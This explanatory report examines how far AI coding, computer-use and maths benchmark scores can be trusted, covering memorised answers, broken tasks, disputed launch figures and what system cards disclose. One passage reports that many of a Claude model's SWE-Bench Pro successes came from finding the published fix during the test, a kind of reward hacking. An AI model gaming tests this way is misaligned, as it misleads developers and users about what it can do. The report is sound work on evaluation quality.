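OpenAI first suspected that its models had seen the answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django had introduced the parameter. Such knowledge, which a human expert on Django might also have, would not help with a company's private code.

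OpenAI then checked how much three companies' models had memorised. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human-written fix and the hidden tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the same information out of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact fix from only a task's identification number. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

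All three models had therefore seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training, but this doesn't show how much their scores benefited. OpenAI published a few striking examples but did not say how many tasks each model had memorised. A model might have solved some of the memorised tasks anyway, and it might also benefit from having seen a fix that it can't recite.

Seeing the answers in training doesn't always raise a model's score. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company checked CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers in its training data, so it wrote altered versions of 100 items. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored slightly higher on the altered versions, which suggests that memorization was not helping them much. Anthropic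 could not write equally difficult variants for MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images, so it left out the score, an omission that readers might reasonably have taken as a sign of a bad result.

### Scores above the ceiling

If no model can fairly pass the 82 broken tasks, the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified is:

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best score at the time, 80.9%, was 2.7 points below the 83.6% a model would get by solving every task that wasn't broken. A model scoring 80.9% must have either solved 97% of those tasks or passed some of the broken ones. The second explanation is more likely because GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, which would be worth 6.2 points if it solved them every time.

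Scores soon rose well above the ceiling. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled a table from developers' documents that lists 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. A model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 tasks, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI considered broken.

The model may have memorized some of the fixes. Anthropic tested for this with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that scored 93.9%. A Claude model compared each fix with the human-written one and estimated the probability that it was memorized. Anthropic then removed suspicious fixes at increasingly strict thresholds, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models at each one. This is good evidence that its lead doesn't come from reciting whole fixes. But the method checks for copied code and comments, so it would probably miss cases where a model had memorized only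 a function's name, which is all that some of the strict tests require.

A model could also guess the right name from the conventions in the surrounding code, in which case the task was difficult but not impossible. OpenAI's engineers may have been too quick to call tasks broken. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers some evidence for this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked maintainers, the programmers who look after open-source projects, to review AI-written fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks. They found valid work on only one task. This suggests that tests that could reject correct work may rarely do so in practice, though the sample is small and some of the models were weak enough to fail for ordinary reasons.

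### The replacement test

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and Da had tried to prevent contamination in that benchmark by using private code and open-source projects whose licences make AI companies less likely to train on them. This seems to have helped, since OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model could recite a complete fix. But the tasks still came from the histories of software projects, so many of the tests had the same faults.

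The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was lenient testing. In one task, users should be able to register for an online forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this requirement. In another task, the tests date from when the project had a bug, so a correct solution fails. A commenter who audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

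OpenAI published its own audit on July 8, 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, which found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

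If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% looks impossible. However, some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and these make a high score easier to get. The ceiling should exclude only the other broken tasks:

| | AI agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Broken mainly because they accept incomplete work | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other broken tasks | 23.3% | 24.7% |
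| Highest score without passing those other tasks | 76.7% | 75.3% |

Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which is 4 to 5 points more than it would have scored by passing every sound task and every lenient one but no others. It must also have passed about 26 to 36 tasks whose instructions or tests should have made it fail, and more if it failed some sound tasks, as seems likely.

The possible explanations are much the same as for SWE-bench Verified, except that models may also find the published fix during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's tests came about this way. This may not explain Anthropic's scores, though, because Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8, which is below the 73.0% that Cursor measured after it blocked such searches.

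Broken tasks can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's tasks reject correct work. One model solves 80% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones, so it scores 60%. Another solves 70% of the sound tasks but has memorized the fixes for a third of the broken ones. It scores 52.5% + 8.3%, or 60.8%, and ranks higher.

### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells coding models and had a commercial reason to want SWE-Bench Pro dropped. Its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the test, almost 22 points behind Mythos 5. The Stack reported that OpenAI announced its audit as it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder had raised a similar suspicion in February, noting that a contaminated test can make rivals, especially open models, look better.

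But much of what OpenAI published was against its own interest. It disowned a benchmark it had created and whose scores it had advertised, and it used its own model's memorised answers as evidence. In July it also had to admit that its February advice had been wrong. Outsiders had already reached similar conclusions about SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The general finding that many tasks are broken is therefore credible, whatever OpenAI's motives.

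It is harder to tell whether the broken tasks favoured any company because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. Mythos 5 passed about 159 more SWE-Bench Pro tasks than GPT-5.5 did, and the audit found 170 to 180 tasks that were broken in ways other than being too lenient. Those tasks could explain the whole gap only if Mythos 5 passed nearly all of them and GPT-5.5 almost none, which is very unlikely, but a smaller distortion is quite possible. Anyone with OpenAI's verdicts and both models' results for each task could compare the models on the sound tasks alone.

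Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an "audit trail" that includes the results of manual reviews, checks for leaked answers and a separate score on any cleaner subset. He wants the same for companies' private tests, which may become more common as public ones fail. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how OpenAI had checked the tasks. Private tasks are harder to memorise, but only the developer can audit them.

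### Tests of speed and computer use

Some coding benchmarks test whether a model can make existing software run faster, and their results can depend on the machine. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the human-written reference solutions for three such benchmarks on four types of cloud computer, three times on each. The table counts the tasks where the reference solution succeeded in all 12 runs.

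| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code | Met the benchmark's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

On SWE-Perf, the typical reference solution changed the running time by only 0.03%, so small timing variations could turn a success into a failure. Results also depend on the scoring rules. Eight systems appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which differ on which system is better in 9 of the 28 possible pairings. On SWE-fficiency, a system's ten worst tasks account for 59% to 83% of the weight in its score.

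Epoch AI reviewed the original OSWorld, which has 361 tasks, and judged that about 10% had serious errors. For example, in one task the model must find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grading program also requires a time of noon on both days. In another, the model must zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, and the grading program accepts any reduction, even one that makes the text unreadable.

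Epoch AI also questioned how far OSWorld's valid tasks measure skill at clicking through programs. A model can complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. Many instructions are ambiguous, so a model that operates the software perfectly can still fail if it guesses the wrong meaning. Higher scores might therefore come largely from better programming or better guesses.

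Scores are also harder to compare over time because the benchmark keeps changing. Its creators revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and had changed about another 10% by the time of Epoch AI's review. If they repair a task that was impossible, the next model tested can score higher without being any better. About 10% of tasks also depend on live websites, which can change at any time.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, had a top score of 90.2% in August. It lists Fable 5 at 86.0% from a single run, close to the 85.0% in R&D World's table, so Anthropic's figure appears to be accurate. But if a tenth of the tasks are still invalid, differences between scores near 90% may reflect errors in the tasks more than differences between the models. The benchmark's creators may have repaired some of those tasks since the review, and OSWorld 2.0 has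 much harder tasks.

### Would the code be accepted?

Even a sound test may set a lower standard than a professional programmer would. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 fixes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each fix into their project, and METR did not tell them who had written it.

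Maintainers sometimes reject good fixes, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

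Some of these fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. The second kind of failure is probably easier to correct. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

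METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores. That result is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The gap may well be smaller for current models. It also matters less to a company whose programmers review and correct the model's work than to one that wants to use the code without reading it.

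## Launches whose published scores were disputed

Developers have published thousands of benchmark scores, and few have caused a public dispute. Four well-documented exceptions are the scores published for OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These cases show how a headline score can mislead, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often that happens. People noticed them because they were unusual and because an outsider could check something, such as the released model, the fine print or an old copy of a web page. A misleading score on a private benchmark would probably have gone undisputed.

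### o3 and FrontierMath

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that customers could not yet use. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, while every model then on offer solved less than 2%. He said o3 achieved this "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana.

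The results OpenAI published in December included both the 25% and a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, and nothing suggests that OpenAI invented the higher figure. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that all its settings were smaller than the version ARC Prize had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, so its benchmark results might differ.

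Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or different problems. Epoch AI used a set of 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. If the later set included the earlier one, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves 45, so even if it failed all the new ones, it would score 45/290, or 15.5%. The rest of the drop must have come from the model, the harness or the amount of computation.

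The 25% score was probably accurate but came from unusual test conditions. Chen disclosed that the test used heavy computation. He didn't warn viewers that customers would get a different model, though OpenAI may not have decided that by December.

OpenAI's relationship with the test caused a separate argument. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but it didn't do so consistently.

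The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* brought the funding to wide attention in January 2025. In the comments, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that his organisation should have insisted on more openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Other commenters replied that OpenAI could benefit without training on them, by trying many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that helped. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed o3's 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen.

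The disappointing result in April is some evidence for Glazer's view. OpenAI presumably had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, so if it had trained o3 on them, the released model would probably have solved more than a tenth of the problems. The result is weaker evidence against the subtler kind of tuning, and the released model wasn't the one that scored 25%.

FrontierMath also had errors that neither side mentioned at the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Errors like these probably made both of o3's scores too low, but they don't explain why one was so much higher than the other.

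Models now have almost no room left to improve on the benchmark. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4, which matches 40 correct answers on the tier's 41 private problems.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. On the usual scale:

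chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A 100-point lead therefore means that voters prefer a model 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means 51%.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautioned that tiny margins separated many models in the ranking.

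LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes so that people could see what had happened. The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name.

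There were also rumours that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions from other benchmarks. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Al-Dahle called this "simply not true". In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

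LeCun described choosing a different version of the model for each test. That is misleading, but it isn't training on the answers, so his remark doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial. LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, since he was leaving to launch his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account of this practice matched what LMArena had already found.

Maverick did score 1417, but under conditions that didn't apply to the model Meta released. If LeCun is right, no single model could achieve all of Meta's other scores. The ranking was also part of the problem, because voters seem to have rewarded a chatty style that may have little to do with ability.

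### How many versions were tested in private

In April 2025, soon after the Llama 4 launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before the launch. The total was 43 including LMArena's separate ranking for image tasks. The researchers had data on about 2 million votes and 243 models, and found the private versions by collecting 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. In the same period, Google had ten private versions, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned.

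Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score. They ran the experiment on the live site with pairs of models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked.

| Models submitted | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

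LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also noted, correctly, that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. But this supports the researchers' argument, because a developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

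The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer could gain. In one place, Singh and colleagues say their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from ten versions; in another, they say it showed about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. It calculated that the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes would score only about 11 points too high, and that even this excess would disappear as new votes came in.

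LMArena's number is about right if luck is the only factor. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high on average. But developers usually submit models that differ, so the winner may really be more popular, in which case new votes will not remove its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair only if voters reward better answers rather than emoticons. Maverick's fall to 32nd probably had more to do with customisation than with luck.

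Developers with more models on LMArena receive more of its users' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on varying amounts of this data. Its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% with none of the data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI grader, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

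LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would correct for luck but not for customisation. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of abandoned versions, which would let readers see how many attempts a developer had needed.

Luck can inflate the top score even without private testing, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated that luck raised the leader's score by more than 1 point on seven of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the data were not enough to distinguish the leader from at least one other model.

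### Grok 3 and the 64 attempts

In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its new Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for school students. Each Grok model answered every question 64 times and was scored on its most common answer, while OpenAI's model answered each question once. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores.

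| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in xAI's chart |

Voting, which takes a model's most common answer over several attempts, raises scores because a model tends to make different mistakes each time. If it is right half the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will nearly always be the most common one. With one attempt each, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high.

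OpenAI employees complained that xAI's chart was misleading. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. Data Phoenix thought this was only partly true, because OpenAI had compared its own models and given the older one 64 attempts to show that the new one could win with a single attempt. xAI's chart, by contrast, made its new model look better.

xAI had not hidden its method. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) states that the 93.3% came from the 64-answer method, and xAI also published the single-attempt scores. The individual numbers were therefore accurate, and the fault lay in comparing results from different test conditions. Sixty-four attempts also cost about 64 times as much as one, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out, as Kowatek reports, that nobody knew what each model had cost to reach its best score.

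The fair comparison doesn't settle which model was better either, because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions and Grok 3's 9-point deficit on a single attempt amounts to about three of them.

xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6, in August 2026, was much less flattering to the company. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post by a writer who had expected to find cherry-picking, counted ten benchmarks and found that xAI had given a competitor the best score on seven. A table like that gives rivals little to complain about, so a list of disputes will leave it out and make developers look worse than a random sample of launches would.

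### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), compares archived copies of the page. Some figures had changed again by the next evening.

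| Figure | First version | After republication | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI also raised one of Astra's coding scores from 57.7% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it raised the scores of two rival models, Fable 5.1 (from 56.6% to 58.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (from 54.5% to 56.4%).

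TNW judged that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. This reasonably describes the republished page, which halved Astra's reported hallucination rate and lowered its main rival's mathematics score by almost 10 points, but it fits the next evening's figures less well. By then, the remaining changes in OpenAI's favour were Fable 5.1's lower mathematics score and an extra 0.2 points for Astra in coding. The changes against OpenAI were two higher medical scores for Anthropic's models and a higher ExploitBench score for Sol, which made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller.

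OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of what available models could do. The mathematics scores fit this explanation fairly well. They match whole numbers of correct answers on 41 problems, so Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34. Two runs of the same model could plausibly differ by that much. But random variation explains only why OpenAI might have had several results, not why it replaced one with another.

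The change to the ExploitBench score did not fit OpenAI's stated aim. The company said the 11.5% came from a reasoning-effort setting that customers can't buy for Sol, and that it was looking into restoring the 5.5%. As with o3, the higher score may well be accurate, but only for a setup that customers can't use.

The hallucination rate is harder to classify. Both models' rates fell and then returned to their original values together, which suggests that OpenAI changed how it ran or graded the test, or briefly published the wrong results. If it published the wrong results, this would be the only one of the four disputes to involve a false score, though one published by mistake. Outsiders can't rerun the test to find out, because it is internal to OpenAI. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions the test contains.

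OpenAI also changed its explanation for withdrawing the post. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the scores. These changes make it harder to take the company's word about the scores, but they aren't evidence that anyone manipulated them. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, settings and grading are still changing. He wants companies that revise a published score to state what changed in the test, which OpenAI could have done in one line beside each revised score.

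## What system cards disclose and what they leave out

Developers can use a model's system card to explain how they obtained a score or why they later changed it. These documents have become very long and contain a good deal of unflattering information, but they omit some basic facts about the tests.

System cards go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues that gave developers a standard format for describing a model to the people who use and study it. In *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration uses "system card" for disclosures about a whole AI system, which often combines several models with other components. Promptfoo's *system cards go hard* suggests that the first system card may have been the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI published one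 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic later published its own.

System cards then grew quickly. According to an article for software testers (Workroom Productions, 2026), Anthropic's June 2024 assessment of Claude 3.5 was six pages long. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages.

### What a current card contains

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, is more than 190 pages long.

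| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Capabilities, including coding, reasoning and computer use | 43 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) | 41 |
| Model welfare | 29 |
| Catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | 23 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 17 |
| Hacking ability and the safeguards against its misuse | 16 |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 10 |

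The scores that buyers see in a launch table take up less than a quarter of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability and alignment. Unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, the results come from the final version of the model with its safeguards on.

OpenAI's system cards are shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews many of these documents at length, called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *GPT-5.6*, he again found that OpenAI left out much that Anthropic would have covered, including fuller work on alignment. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading, and Anthropic's were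 the longest.

Even long system cards can be hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some companies reported dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, often on different benchmarks or under different conditions. Mowshowitz suggested in *GPT 5.5* that every company should run all the tests that any of them runs. That would also make selective reporting harder, because a missing result would stand out.

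Comparing two cards from the same company can be hard too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions of them and may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI also replaced some of its tests for AI self-improvement, because models had nearly maxed out one and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Those are good reasons, but results from the replaced tests can't be compared directly with results from the new ones. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had forecast how often that model would misbehave in real use, but by July it had changed its forecasting method so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts.

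### Item counts and margins of error

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives the number of items in many of its tests of dangerous abilities, so readers can work out a standard error even where the company doesn't provide one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on a test of finding mistakes in 108 laboratory procedures. OpenAI's warning level is 54%, which matches the score of a strong human expert. The standard error is 4.8 points, so the model scored a little over two standard errors below the warning level, and luck in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap.

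In another test, on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, a smaller model called GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct answers. The warning level is 80%. The test has only 60 questions and a standard error of 4.7 points, so the model's true score could be above or below that level. OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards anyway.

Outside testers' results in the same card are also fairly easy to assess. Irregular, a security company, gave full counts for its test of whether models can find and exploit unknown software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. The difference is 4.3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.6, which fits Irregular's verdict that the new model was as strong as the old one or slightly stronger. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network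 in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

OpenAI is less forthcoming about its hallucination test, which probably matters to more customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the test used real ChatGPT conversations that people had flagged for factual errors, and measured how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. As Reuel and Hardy complained, it doesn't give the number of conversations, so readers can't judge the brief change in Astra's published rate from 4.2% to 2%. A change of that size would come from about four answers on a test with 200 items, but from 110 on a test with 5,000, where chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

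OpenAI discloses in the Astra card that it built its main safety benchmarks around cases where its existing models had done badly. It also says that it generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) with programs told to defeat earlier models. Such tests can exaggerate how much a new model has improved. Suppose two equally good models each give bad answers to 10% of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up only of questions that the older model always gets wrong, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 90%.

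OpenAI warns that the older models' scores on the jailbreak prompts don't represent ordinary use. It also took half of those prompts from an attacking program that it hadn't used to produce training data. This is a sensible check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

### Reports on open models

Companies that release open models often publish a technical report instead of a system card. *The novelty exposed* covers 40 reports, chosen at random from the 64 eligible ones linked from the documentation of a widely used software library.

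| What the report contains | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The amount of text used in the main phase of training | 29 |
| Some or all rival scores copied from other reports | 22 |
| The computing power used in training | 12 |
| Rival models rerun under one setup | 8 |
| Any third-party evaluation | 8 |
| More than one training run, or the spread between runs | 4 |
| Training data described well enough to reassemble | 2 |

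Developers sometimes have to copy a rival's published scores because they can't run the rival's model. For its report on Mistral 7B, the French company Mistral instead reran every comparison model with its own software.

Few developers can afford to train a large model twice, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards described more than one training run. When a developer changes its training method and gets a better model, the improvement may therefore be due to luck in that run. Rerunning the benchmark won't reveal this, because it tests the same trained model again. Developers that can't afford a second run can still disclose that they did only one.

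Developers also rarely test their explanations for a good result. The 40 reports contain 73 claims about new features of a model's design or training. Developers tested only 19 of these claims by comparing models with and without the feature while keeping model size and training data the same. Some of the other claims are probably true, but a high benchmark score for the finished model is weak evidence for any one of them.

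Language models coded the reports for this study, and no human checked their work. Two models from different companies read each report independently, a third settled disagreements, and a program confirmed that the quotations they relied on were real. The models often disagreed about whether a report described its training data fully, so the count of two for that item is the least reliable in the table. Sampling error is a smaller concern because the sample covers most of the 64 eligible reports. The share of all 64 with any third-party evaluation is probably between 12% and 28%.

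The sample also left out models with no linked paper, which are the least documented, so open models as a whole are probably worse documented than the table suggests. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and test it. A missing outside evaluation is a bigger problem for a closed model, because its developer can restrict who tests it before launch and can withdraw the model later.

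### Late and missing cards

A system card published weeks after launch doesn't help people who have already relied on the launch scores. Late cards were a common complaint in the spring of 2025, and the best-known example was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company released before its card. *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* (Tom's Guide, May 2025) describes a wider pattern of reports that were missing at launch, came months later or never appeared. xAI missed its own deadline for a promised safety report on its Grok models. OpenAI, which faced similar criticism, opened a web page where it would update its safety results between launches.

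The largest developers now seem to publish their system cards more promptly. OpenAI's card for Astra is dated the day of the launch, and its card for GPT-5.6 was available before the model's general release. Anthropic says it publishes a card with every model. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation. New legal duties to publish may have contributed.

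Even a system card published on time may not cover exactly what customers buy. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5-Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with much more computation for each request. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tests the Pro version separately only where it thinks the difference matters. He considers this mostly acceptable, though extra computation can raise a model's dangerous abilities as well as its coding scores. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a variant with fewer restrictions, so OpenAI's card doesn't contain SecureBio's results for the final product.

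### What developers correct afterwards

Developers sometimes revise a card after publishing it, and the better ones keep a dated list of changes. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 for ARC-AGI-1, an older test of abstract reasoning. It had written that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set, but it had combined the public training and test sets and trained on part of the mixture. The original card charted scores on the public test set, which could therefore have included puzzles from the model's training. Anthropic replaced those scores with ARC Prize's scores on puzzles it had not used in training.

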